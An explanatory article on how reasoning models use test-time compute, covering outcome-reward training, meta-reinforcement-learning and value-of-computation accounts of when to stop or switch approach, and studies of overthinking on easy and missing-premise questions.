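# Overthinking, underthinking and inverse scaling in reasoning models

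## Reasoning models, traces and test-time compute

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning on final answers, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. A trace is the chain of thought for one question, and it can run from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to tens of thousands. Test-time compute is the computation used to answer questions rather than to train the model, and researchers mostly measure it in reasoning tokens. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made the approach widely known. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published its weights and training recipe.

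Longer reasoning often improves a model's answers, but models use it badly in several ways. Overthinking is continuing to reason after it has stopped being useful. Underthinking is abandoning a promising line of reasoning before working it through. Inverse scaling in test-time compute means that accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer.

### Training on the final answer

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions to imitate. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes sixteen attempts at each question during training. A program checks each final answer against the known one, or runs the code against test cases, and gives a reward for a correct result. It gives a second reward, of equal weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Neither reward depends on the content of the reasoning.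 A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is called an outcome reward.

The training algorithm compares the sixteen attempts with one another. If attempt *i* earned reward $r_i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four of the sixteen attempts are right and all sixteen meet the format, so the format reward cancels out. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6, so the update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely.

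Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. A trace that wandered for five thousand tokens before reaching the answer gets the same +1.7 as one that went straight there, so the wandering is reinforced too. This is the main criticism of outcome reward that Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) make in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. On easy questions, if all sixteen attempts are right, every advantage is zero, so the reward doesn't push the model towards shorter traces or anything else.

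During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME, a contest for strong US high-school students) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew longer. DeepSeek's researchers attribute the growth in length "solely" to the model's own adaptation, which is a little too strong. At step 8,200 of 10,400, they doubled the 32,768-token cap on each attempt, and they report that both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The reward did not directly favor long traces. Presumably traces grew longer because long ones were right more often, and the higher cap left room for further growth late in training.

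Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a reasoning model, but there are others. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 questions, with traces collected from a Google reasoning model. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on sixteen GPUs and did not reward correct answers. The resulting model, s1-32B, writes long traces because it learned to continue text of that type.

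### What a trace contains

A trace mixes derivations, checks and changes of approach, and ends with a final answer. In a short example from Muennighoff and colleagues, s1-32B is asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". It goes through the word letter by letter, misses one of the two r's near the end, and arrives at 2. The researchers then block it from finishing and insert the word "Wait". The model checks its work by re-reading the question and counting again, and answers 3.

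R1-Zero learned to write words like "Wait" without any help. In one trace that DeepSeek published, the model has to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides, reaches a fourth-degree equation, breaks off with "Wait, wait", and decides to redo the problem step by step. It starts again by squaring both sides. It is hard to tell from the wording whether this is a check or a new approach. This ambiguity matters for measurement because researchers often use these words to divide a trace into parts. Qu and colleagues, for example, start a new "episode" wherever "Wait" or "Alternatively" interrupts the reasoning.

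In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, OpenAI said it would show users a model-written summary and hide the raw chain of thought. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor an unaltered chain of thought. Anyone outside the company who wants to find where the right answer first appeared in a trace needs a model that shows its raw reasoning, such as R1.

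### One long trace or many

There are two basic ways to use more computation on a question. Sequential scaling lengthens a single trace, so that later steps can build on earlier ones. Parallel scaling draws many separate traces and chooses among their answers, for instance by majority vote. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, add search over unfinished traces, in which a scoring rule drops the weak ones and extends the strong ones. They reasonably object to papers that treat all of these as one "budget", since each fails differently.

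When a model samples many answers in parallel, the failures come mostly from choosing among them. Hariri and colleagues tested several models on 120 competition problems, and the one that did best with a single answer per question got 75.6% right. When it gave eighty answers per question, at least one was correct on 91.7% of the problems, but a vote among the eighty reached only 78.3%. Choosing the answer with the highest average token probability scored 65.8%, which is worse than giving a single answer. A better selection method helps a great deal. o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one sample, 83% with a vote among 64, and 93% when OpenAI ranked 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function.

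Sequential scaling produces a single trace, so there is no need to choose among several answers, but there is also no second trace to fall back on. If the model misreads the question early, it has to notice and fix the mistake later in the same trace. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a successor to s1-32B needed fewer tokens when it reasoned sequentially, but that parallel sampling could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the samples run at the same time. Overthinking, underthinking and inverse scaling all arise within a single trace, so the discussion from here on focuses on sequential scaling and uses parallel sampling mainly for comparison.

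### Why developers lengthened the trace

The o1 announcement plotted AIME accuracy against training compute and against test-time compute, and both curves rose smoothly. OpenAI wrote that performance "consistently improves" with more time spent thinking. Muennighoff and colleagues then got a similar rise by suppressing the ending each time s1-32B tried to finish and appending "Wait". Accuracy on AIME 2024 went from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of thirty, and flattened out by the sixth "Wait". Suppressing the ending too often could send the model into repetitive loops. OpenAI has since deprecated o1, and its claim now stands as a finding about one model on exams of a certain type. More reasoning can still improve accuracy. Hariri and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning effort, on 186 recent competition problems, sampled eighty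 answers to each, and let a second model choose among them. Accuracy was 58% at low effort, 76% at medium and 82% at high. But 16% of the high-effort responses hit the 81,920-token cap, compared with none at low effort, and the paper notes that "scaling" does not imply that accuracy keeps rising with budget. In earlier work, Qu and colleagues cut traces from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 at successive points and forced an answer at each. In the longest traces, accuracy stopped rising with further reasoning and sometimes fell.

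### Two slot machines, twenty pulls

Within a trace, a reasoning model faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, a long-standing problem in reinforcement learning that is usually explained with slot machines. A player has twenty pulls to use on two machines, one of which pays a coin 70% of the time and the other 40%, but does not know which is which. Pulling a machine to learn how often it pays is exploration, and pulling the one that currently looks best is exploitation.

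Over twenty pulls, a player who knew the better machine would expect 14 coins, and one who picked a machine blindly and stayed with it would expect 11. If the player instead tries each machine three times and then commits to whichever paid more, tossing a coin if they tie, the six test pulls bring in 3.3 coins on average. The player then picks the better machine about 77% of the time, so the remaining fourteen pulls earn about 0.63 each, or 8.8 coins, for a total of 12.1. Testing each machine only once gives 11.8. Testing each seven times gives 11.7, because the player knows more but has only six pulls left to use that knowledge. Testing each ten times uses up all the pulls and gives 11, the same as choosing blindly.

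A programmer could write a good rule for this game by hand, but meta-reinforcement learning produces one through training. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) generated many slot-machine problems with random payout rates and trained one neural network across all of them. A slow outer loop changes the network's weights to raise the total payout over a whole game. Within a game the weights stay fixed. The network receives its last action and whether it won a coin, and adapts only through its running memory of both. Exploration earns no reward of its own, but it helps because what the network finds out early raises its winnings later in the same game, as the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes about this design.

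With five machines and ten pulls, the trained network averaged 6.7 coins, against 5.0 for random play and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical rule for such problems. With fifty machines and five hundred pulls, it fell behind the Gittins index, averaging 438.9 against 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same type of network to copy the Gittins rule, and it matched the rule. The network could therefore carry out a better search than reinforcement learning had found for it. A language model's poor search may likewise come from its training and not from any limit on what the model could do.

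### The analogy, and where it breaks

*Optimizing LLM test-time compute involves solving a meta-RL problem* (Setlur, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies this picture to reasoning models. Training across many problems is the outer loop. Writing one trace is the inner episode, during which the weights stay fixed and the text so far serves as memory. Each new problem is like a pair of slot machines with unknown payouts, since the model does not know which answer will count as correct. Starting a different approach is exploration, and continuing the current one is exploitation. On this reading, a model overthinks when it keeps exploring after it should have committed to an approach, and underthinks when it abandons a good approach after a single setback.

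In the slot-machine game, every pull counts towards the total, so wasted exploration lowers the reward. By contrast, an outcome reward like the one that trained R1-Zero depends only on the final answer, so extra tokens carry no penalty until the attempt hits the length cap. Qu and colleagues change the training signal to address this difference, using a formal account of when further reasoning is worth the extra tokens.

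The more serious problem is the lack of feedback. A slot machine player sees whether each pull pays, but a model working alone, for example on a mathematics problem, gets no signal during its trace of whether an attempt succeeded. The reward comes only in training, after the trace ends. Language models can learn to explore when they get feedback. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models three attempts at each of several games, such as Wordle and Minesweeper, kept the results of earlier attempts in context, and rewarded the number of successes. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched GPT-5.2 on a maze game and Mastermind, neither of which it had seen in training.

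Setlur and colleagues anticipate the objection. They argue that a trace can still yield information without any outside signal, because each stretch of reasoning can improve the model's estimate of the right answer. When the model has only its own checks, they add the condition that checking an answer must be easier than producing one. The square-root equation meets this condition at least in part, because one can substitute a candidate root and see whether the two sides agree. Counting the letters in "raspberry" does not meet it, because a second count takes the same work as the first, and when the two disagree the model learns that one of them is wrong but not which. s1-32B went with the later count, which happened to be right. Setlur and colleagues concede that their argument still needs formal work.

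## When a reasoner should stop and when it should change approach

Judging whether a trace is too long, or a change of approach too early, requires an account of what a good reasoner would have done at the same point. Two bodies of theory offer one. Meta-reinforcement learning describes the search inside a trace, and rational metareasoning, an older idea from artificial intelligence research, gives a rule for deciding whether more thinking is worth the time and computation it takes.

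### A trace as a series of attempts

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that textbooks print finished proofs and omit the failed attempts behind them. One example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, which has a solution a few sentences long. A handful of the more than 600 contestants found it, and most of the others tried standard tools that led nowhere. A model that learns from the printed solution is not exposed to that search. Xiang and colleagues call this search the "meta chain of thought" and argue that a model should learn to write it out before answering.

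Like Setlur and colleagues, Xiang and colleagues describe the search as a meta-reinforcement learning problem, but they count each attempt inside the trace as an episode, rather than the whole trace. Because real traces seldom contain complete attempts, they also allow the model to end an attempt early, once it has yielded the information it was meant to provide, and to return to any earlier point in the reasoning without starting again from the question. With these additions, the description covers any search that a model can write out as text, including a search through a branching tree.

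Whether a model learns to explore depends partly on which attempts earn reward. Duan and colleagues rewarded their slot-machine network throughout the game. If a model makes *K* attempts at one question and its rewards are summed, a failed exploratory attempt lowers the total, and Xiang and colleagues warn that training can then collapse into repeating one safe answer. A variant called E-RL² counts only the last attempt, so the model can use the first *K* − 1 to explore.

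Gehring and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model to write a program, receive the results of some public tests, and revise. The model earns a reward only if its last version passes a separate set of hidden tests. This training raised a 70-billion-parameter model from 27.5% of test problems solved to 40.1%, while supervised fine-tuning left it at 27.2%. When the researchers replaced the test results with results from an unrelated problem, the model still improved with further revisions, though less than with genuine feedback. So a second attempt can help even without useful outside feedback, which a model normally lacks when it reasons through a mathematics problem.

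Xiang and colleagues were more doubtful about whether training discovers new ways to search. In the number game Countdown, a model trained on written-out searches solved about 1% of the problems that hand-written search programs had failed to solve, and reinforcement learning then raised this to at most 4%. They also thought it unlikely that reinforcement learning alone had produced the reasoning models of the time, writing that "meta-RL does not arise from standard RL". DeepSeek had not yet disclosed how it trained R1, and its account of R1-Zero, which appeared later the same month, weakens the claim because that model learned to backtrack with an outcome reward and no worked solutions. The two positions are close, however, because an outcome reward on a long trace counts only the final answer. If the attempts inside the trace are episodes, the reward already has the form of E-RL².

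Qu and colleagues turn the same picture into a measure, cumulative regret. Divide a trace into *k* episodes. After each one, compare the model's chance of success if it had to answer immediately, $J_j$, with the chance of the best model attainable within the same number of episodes, $J_j^*$, and add up the gaps:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \left( J_j^* - J_j \right)$$

Suppose the best attainable chances of a correct answer after three episodes are 40%, 70% and 90%. A model at 30%, 60% and 90% has a regret of 0.2, and one at 30%, 30% and 90% has a regret of 0.5. An outcome reward cannot distinguish the two, because both end at 90%. Qu and colleagues prefer regret to rewarding short traces, since a model that learns to succeed in the fewest tokens may commit to an answer too early on hard problems. Nobody has the best attainable model to compare against, so in practice they track how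 the accuracy of forced answers changes along the trace.

### Beliefs over candidate answers

Regret measures how well a search went but doesn't explain why a reasoner should change approach at one moment rather than another. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for an explanation. They first argue that ordinary reinforcement learning does not provide one.

Zhang and colleagues start with a training question whose correct answer is fixed. The best policy for that question goes straight to the answer. A wrong step followed by a correction takes more tokens than the right step alone, so reflection can only reduce the reward when tokens are limited or later rewards count for less. Exploration helps the model find the answer during training, but afterwards the model can repeat what it found. They call this learning Markovian because the policy needs only the current state,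 not the history of its attempts and their rewards. A model that has memorized the answers can earn the highest possible reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether high training reward requires reflection by training a model with an outcome reward and a cap of 32 tokens per response, over several passes through the data. Its training accuracy rose to the level of a model with a 1,024-token cap, and its responses shrank until it printed only the answer. It did poorly on new problems. The result supports the conclusion that high training reward does not require reflection, but leaves open whether reflection will appear anyway. A model that cannot memorize its whole training set may well need to reflect to earn reward on it, and the researchers claim only that ordinary training does not guarantee reflection.

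Their alternative treats the correct answer as unknown. In Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, the policy holds beliefs, in the sense of probabilities, over a set of hypotheses about which answer will earn the reward. It maximizes the reward averaged over those beliefs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M} \mid h_t)} \left[ r_{\mathcal{M}}(s_t, a_t) \right] \right]$$

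Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a hypothesis, $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, and $r_{\mathcal{M}}(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward that action $a_t$ would earn in state $s_t$ if $\mathcal{M}$ were true. An action can now be worth taking because it changes the reasoner's beliefs, even if it is unlikely to succeed.

In a tree with four end points, each equally likely to be the right answer, a policy that settles on one in advance succeeds 25% of the time. An adaptive policy tries one end point and, if it receives no reward, rules it out, returns to the start and tries another, so it always succeeds in the end. A tree of depth *d* has $2^d$ end points, so the success rates are $1/2^d$ for the fixed policy and 1 for the adaptive one. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that the adaptive policy's advantage can be exponential.

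The comparison overstates the adaptive policy's advantage. The set-up includes a move back to the start, but the proof counts only one descent for the Markovian policy. If a policy without memory also went back and chose at random each time, it would find the right one of four end points within four tries 68% of the time. The adaptive policy is certain to find the right end point eventually, but with ten levels and 1,024 end points it needs about 512 tries on average. Memory still helps because it keeps the search from repeating failed candidates. The benefit is clearest when information comes from outside. *ECHO* (2026) proves a similar gap for tasks in which external observations reveal a hidden variable, since a policy that ignores those observations cannot act on what they reveal.

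Changing approach helps when evidence has ruled out the current candidate or made it much less likely. However, a model that says it will change approach may not do so. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models invoked exploration in 92% of traces, but how strongly they stated that intention did not correlate with how novel their chosen experiments were.

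### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues first tried the idea on a toy task. A small network writes one of the tokens 0, 1 or 2 at each step and earns a reward when it has written the prompt token three times in a row. It has 29 steps, just enough to fit all 27 possible triplets into one sequence. The prompt is 0 or 1 during training and 2 at test time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the network quickly memorized 000 and 111 and generalized poorly. The Bayes-adaptive version, BARL, rewards the network for each candidate triplet it has not yet written, since those already written have evidently failed. BARL did well on the unseen prompt, and better still when the researchers narrowed the candidates to 000, 111 and 222.

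This shows that a network can learn to work through alternatives, but it is weak evidence about language models. The candidate set contains 222, so BARL gives direct credit during training for writing the test answer. The episode also ends when an attempt succeeds, so a continuing episode signals to the network that its last attempt failed.

For mathematics, the model writes five traces per training question, and their final answers, together with the correct one, become the hypotheses. At the end of every 128-token step, the method weights each hypothesis by two factors. The first is the probability that the model would give that answer if it had to stop there. The second shrinks when the progress the hypothesis predicts differs from the progress observed, where progress means the rise in the model's probability of giving the target answer. A hypothesis that looked likely loses weight when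 its predictions don't match the observed progress, and this is the signal to switch.

BARL's gains in accuracy were small. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, it beat plain outcome reward by 1.9 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (60.3% against 58.4%) and by 1.6 points on a 7-billion-parameter one. On an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the only one of the three derived from a reasoning model, the gain was 0.4 points, no larger than the variation between training runs. The savings in tokens were larger, with the small Qwen model using up to 50% fewer tokens under BARL than under outcome reward for the same kind of problem. The untrained version of that model reflected more often and was less accurate, so the number of reflections is a poor guide to how useful they are.

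Two limits matter for long traces. Training responses stopped at 1,024 tokens, but the distilled model averaged 2,008 tokens on AIME 2024, so Zhang and colleagues left AIME out of their main results. The more basic limit is that the elimination step depends on observed rewards, which a model doesn't receive when answering a new question. Training has to teach it to estimate them from its own text, and if the estimate is wrong, the model will eliminate good candidates or keep bad ones. The researchers also tried to capture uncertainty with an ensemble of value estimates, but this failed, probably because the members shared most of their parameters.

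### What one more check is worth

The Bayes-adaptive account deals mainly with changing approach. For stopping, the clearest standard is the value of computation, which Russell and Wefald introduced in 1991. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it as

$$\text{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{P(b' \mid c)}\left[ \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U(a') \mid b'] - \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b] \right] - \text{cost}(c)$$

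The reasoner has beliefs *b* and can carry out a computation *c*, such as checking a line of algebra, which would change its beliefs to *b'*. The expression inside the brackets is the expected usefulness *U* of the best answer after the computation, minus that of the best answer now. The formula then subtracts the cost of the computation. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), the reasoner should choose computations that maximize reward minus cost, and stop when none has a positive value. Such a reasoner would also think longer about questions that are worth more, but work cited in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports that reasoning models respond only weakly to point values when dividing a token budget.

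A worked example makes the rule concrete. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. Suppose an answer is right with probability *p*. A check repairs a wrong answer with probability 0.25 and spoils a right one with probability 0.01. The expected gain in accuracy from one check is

$$0.25(1-p) - 0.01p = 0.25 - 0.26p$$

The gain is zero at *p* = 0.25/0.26, or about 96%. The last column of the table subtracts two points of accuracy for each check to account for the tokens it uses.

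| Chance that the answer is right | Gain from one check (points) | Gain after the charge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +9.4 | +7.4 |
| 80% | +4.2 | +2.2 |
| 90% | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| 96% | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| 98% | −0.5 | −2.5 |

With the charge, the break-even point falls from 96% to about 88%. A model that starts at 60% should check six times, which brings it to about 90%, and then stop, because a seventh check would add only 1.5 points. A model that starts at 98% should not check at all, because repeated checks would lower its accuracy towards 96%.

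Both error rates are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If the spoiling rate is 5% instead of 1%, even checks that use no compute stop being useful once *p* reaches 83%. The example also assumes that the sixth check is as good at finding mistakes as the first, which is optimistic if the model repeats the same reasoning each time. Finally, the model has to estimate *p* from its own trace.

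This example differs from the theory because further computation can lower accuracy. In the formula, a reasoner with accurate probabilities never expects to lose accuracy by computing, since it can keep its old answer if the new information doesn't justify a change. Its only reason to stop is the time and compute that continuing would take. If further checks lower a model's accuracy on average, the model is handling their results badly.

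Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, studied a setting where further revision cannot make the result worse, because the system keeps the best version so far. Three models (Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1) wrote programs and revised them up to ten times, and after each round a test suite scored the program for correctness, speed and memory use. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew steadily by a quarter of a cent to one cent per round. Under these conditions the best policy is to stop once the score passes a threshold that is the same whether one round remains or nine, so the system only needs to look one round ahead. On 50 new tasks this rule gave a better balance of quality and cost than stopping after any fixed number of rounds from one to six.

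A trace offers no such assurance. No test suite scores its intermediate answers, and a later answer can replace a better one. Looking one step ahead can also mislead, because, as *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) points out, the value of a computation includes the later computations it makes possible. Suppose each of two steps lowers the score by two points, and completing both adds ten. A reasoner that looks only one step ahead sees a loss of two points and stops, although taking both steps would gain six. This often happens in mathematics, where setting up an equation does nothing for the answer until someone solves it.

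### When to leave a line of reasoning

Stopping too soon within one approach is closely related to switching too soon between approaches. In another example with invented numbers, a model has 7,000 tokens left. Its current line of reasoning needs 1,000 more tokens to finish and will work with probability 0.3. A fresh line needs 3,000 tokens and also works with probability 0.3. The example assumes that the lines succeed or fail independently, that the model can tell when one has worked, and that it does not return to a line it has dropped.

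If the model finishes the current line first, it has 6,000 tokens left for two fresh ones. All three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so it succeeds about 66% of the time. If it abandons the current line immediately, it can complete two fresh lines, with 1,000 tokens left over, and succeeds 51% of the time. If it drops every line after 2,000 tokens, it never finishes one and has no chance of success, even though it uses most of its budget and its trace would look exploratory.

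In this example, the model can finish its current line and still try two fresh ones, because two fresh lines leave 1,000 tokens unused. With 6,000 tokens left, finishing the current line leaves room for only one fresh line instead of two. If the current line has a 30% chance of success, finishing or abandoning it gives the same 51% overall chance. But if the model finds a contradiction that rules out the current line, finishing it lowers the overall chance to 30%, while abandoning it still gives 51%. Abandoning a line that can no longer succeed is therefore a justified switch, not underthinking, and is the hypothesis elimination that Zhang and colleagues describe.

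The remaining work matters as much as the chance of success. If the budget is ample and the aim is to use as few tokens as possible, a reasoner should try approaches in order of their probability of success per token, highest first. Suppose the current approach needs 1,000 more tokens, while a new one would take 3,000 and has a 30% chance of success. The reasoner should then finish the current approach first as long as its chance is above 10%. A count of how often a model changes approach therefore cannot show whether it changes too often without information on how promising each abandoned approach was and how close it was to the end.

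### When extra tokens cost nothing

These standards depend on a penalty for using tokens, but the outcome reward that trained R1-Zero had no such penalty below the length cap. If we remove the penalty from the stopping example and assume that a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the gain from one more check becomes 0.25(1 − *p*). This is positive whenever there is any doubt about the answer and zero at complete certainty. Stopping therefore never earns more than continuing, so the reward doesn't train the model to stop.

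Several of these papers suggest that when a model should stop depends on how its tokens are limited or penalized. Zhang and colleagues note that if a model can write without limit and later rewards count in full, a wrong step that it eventually corrects earns as much as the right step. They offer this as a partial explanation of why reflection can appear in training. Xiang and colleagues plot the reward from picking the best of a growing number of samples. The curve keeps rising if there is no penalty on tokens, but rises and then falls if there is one. Qu and colleagues add that a model trained with a generous budget may fail to finish when a user allows it fewer tokens.

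If checks do some harm, an outcome reward favors stopping, but only weakly. At *p* = 0.98 in the example, an unnecessary check lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, or one lost reward in every 200 attempts. The difference will rarely show up in training that compares sixteen attempts at a question. Some training objectives penalize length directly. Xiang and colleagues propose shrinking the reward by a constant factor for every token. De Sabbata and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to length, and their two Llama models wrote 23% and 32% fewer tokens than under a method that selects traces by correctness alone, with no loss of accuracy.

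## Repeated checking on easy problems

An outcome reward gives a model little reason to stop. Unneeded checks are easiest to see on easy questions, where there is little left to find out after the first answer. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, for the sum of 2 and 3. The response reached 5 after 39 tokens but continued to 901. It contains thirteen solutions, including a count of objects, a check by subtraction and one that uses binary and Roman numerals. On average, reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens on this question as conventional language models to reach the same answer.

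The first systematic study of the problem tested QwQ and R1 on ASDIV (2,305 elementary-school word problems), GSM8K (1,319 grade-school problems that take several steps) and MATH500 (500 high-school competition problems, graded from level 1 to level 5). A Llama model then split each response into "solutions", which are stretches of text that contain an explicit answer, whether a full derivation or a one-line recheck.

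### Two measures of waste

Outcome efficiency is the share of a response that the model needed to reach its first correct answer, averaged over *N* questions:

$$E_{\text{outcome}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} c_i \cdot \frac{F_i}{L_i}$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of response *i* in tokens, $F_i$ is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer, and $c_i$ is 1 if any solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise. For the sum of 2 and 3, this gives 39/901, or 4.3%.

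Process efficiency ignores correctness and looks at variety:

$$E_{\text{process}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \frac{D_i}{L_i}$$

$D_i$ counts the tokens in solutions that use a strategy not yet seen in the same response. GPT-4o sorted the thirteen solutions into seven strategies. Only the first solution for each strategy counts, so $D$ = 39 + 109 + 39 + 29 + 29 + 19 + 59 = 323, and process efficiency is 323/901, or 35.8%.

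Outcome efficiency relies on hindsight. A response that reaches the right answer and then confirms it once, with a check of equal length, scores only 50%, although the first answer could not be known to be right before the check. A response with no correct solution scores zero whatever its length, so the average mixes accuracy with waste. Because $c_i$ is 1 when the right answer appears anywhere, a response that finds it and then replaces it with a wrong one is not penalized for the mistake itself. Process efficiency is generous in a different way, because it counts the first conversion of 2 + 3 into another number system as useful work.

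### Rounds, tokens and accuracy

The raw counts are easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues compared the two reasoning models with two conventional ones that write a single solution:

| Model | ASDIV | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (conventional) | 95.6%, 166 tokens | 92.6%, 220 tokens | 75.4%, 553 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B (conventional) | 96.3%, 213 tokens | 95.8%, 317 tokens | 86.8%, 593 tokens |
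| QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9%, 742 tokens | 94.8%, 773 tokens | 93.0%, 2,408 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1%, 845 tokens | 96.4%, 1,056 tokens | 96.4%, 2,704 tokens |

On ASDIV, R1 used four times as many tokens as Qwen2.5-Math and scored 0.8 points higher in accuracy. On MATH500, it used about four and a half times as many and scored 9.6 points higher. On GSM8K, QwQ used more than twice as many tokens as Qwen2.5-Math and scored a point lower.

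Most of the extra text on easy problems comes after the first answer. When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time, and it generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution averaged 287 tokens, or 38.7% of the response. The second solution often repeated the first one's method, and the third more often tried a new one.

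The models also wrote more solutions for easier problems. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions per problem on the two easiest levels of MATH500 and 3.0 on the two hardest, while R1 averaged 4.6 and 3.9. Total tokens still rose with difficulty because the solutions to harder problems were longer.

### Training the habit away

Chen and colleagues then trained QwQ to prefer shortened versions of its own responses. The model answered each training question ten times, and the researchers discarded the wrong responses. They cut each remaining response down to its first correct solution and one more that reached the same answer, which served as a check. For each question, they then used SimPO, a preference-training method, to make the shortest of these cut responses more likely relative to the longest original response.

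On MATH500, the retrained model averaged 1,331 tokens instead of 2,408, and its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.8%. The researchers report the saving as 48.6%, but their results table gives 44.7% for MATH500 and 48.6% for ASDIV. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 94.8% to 96.0% with 46% fewer tokens. On AIME 2024, the model solved one fewer of the thirty problems, again with 46% fewer tokens. The training examples were edited samples from QwQ itself, so the model could already produce most of their content, but its original training had not taught it to prefer the shorter form.

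*Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the many other remedies that followed. Some methods stop a trace once the model's confidence in a trial answer passes a threshold, others block words such as "wait", and one training scheme gives a larger reward for a correct answer the earlier it comes.

### An early guess that disagrees

*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models check so much because they form a guess from the question alone and keep checking when their reasoning reaches a different answer. Asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", R1 guesses 2 if it has to answer at once. When it reasons, it gets 3 and then starts to doubt that answer.

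To measure the model's guess, the researchers closed its reasoning section before it wrote anything there and collected 64 immediate answers to each question. They compared these with the answer the model gave after reasoning normally, and split the questions into two halves by how far apart the two were. Reasoning traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half where they were further apart. This held for R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, on letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME problems.

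Hard questions could produce both bad guesses and long traces, so the correlation alone shows little. Dang and colleagues reply that the reasoning before the first answer was about equally long whether the guess was near or far, so the difference in length came from the checking. In one of two interventions on the 14-billion-parameter model, they deleted the question from its context as soon as the first answer appeared. The text after that point shrank by 31% to 53%, and accuracy held up or improved on most of the tasks. But deleting the question also removes what the model would check its answer against, so the trace might have shortened regardless of what had caused the checking.

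In the other, better test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on fifty rephrasings of a statement answering one letter-counting question, then asked that question. When the answer in the statement was wrong, traces averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 for a control that had learned unrelated wrong statements. When it was correct, they averaged 412, compared with 601 for its control. The shorter traces may show only that a model checks less when it knows the answer. The longer traces are hard to explain without some conflict between the model's guess and its reasoning, although they come from one model on one simple task.

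The early guess cannot fully explain the repeated checking. A model's immediate guess for 2 + 3 is surely 5, which agrees with its reasoning, and QwQ still wrote thirteen solutions. Chen and colleagues' training method also doesn't remove the effect of the guess. When Dang and colleagues reproduced it on letter counting with ordinary fine-tuning, traces became about half as long, but those with a distant guess were still 27% longer than the others, compared with 31% before. A version that used preference training widened the gap to 46%. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, discusses both the early-guess account and evidence that a model's internal activations carry a signal of whether its answer is correct, which the model fails to use reliably when it checks itself. If that is right, the model already has the information it needs to stop, but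 training has not linked that information to the decision to stop.

### Questions with a missing premise

Checking doesn't help when a question leaves out necessary information. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) built 50 formulas with undefined variables and mismatched the stories and questions of 300 elementary word problems. They also removed a needed fact from 582 GSM8K problems and 58 competition problems. When asked only "What is the value of a?", R1 generated thousands of tokens over several minutes and then answered 2.

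On the GSM8K problems, R1 averaged 1,226 tokens when the question was intact and 3,246 when a premise was missing, and it pointed out the gap in only 16.5% of the incomplete questions. GPT-4o, a conventional model, wrote about 200 tokens either way and pointed out the gap in 46.9%. In 95.5% of R1's responses, the trace included a doubt about whether the question was solvable, on average in the second step, but the thousands of tokens that followed mostly led the model away from this useful finding.

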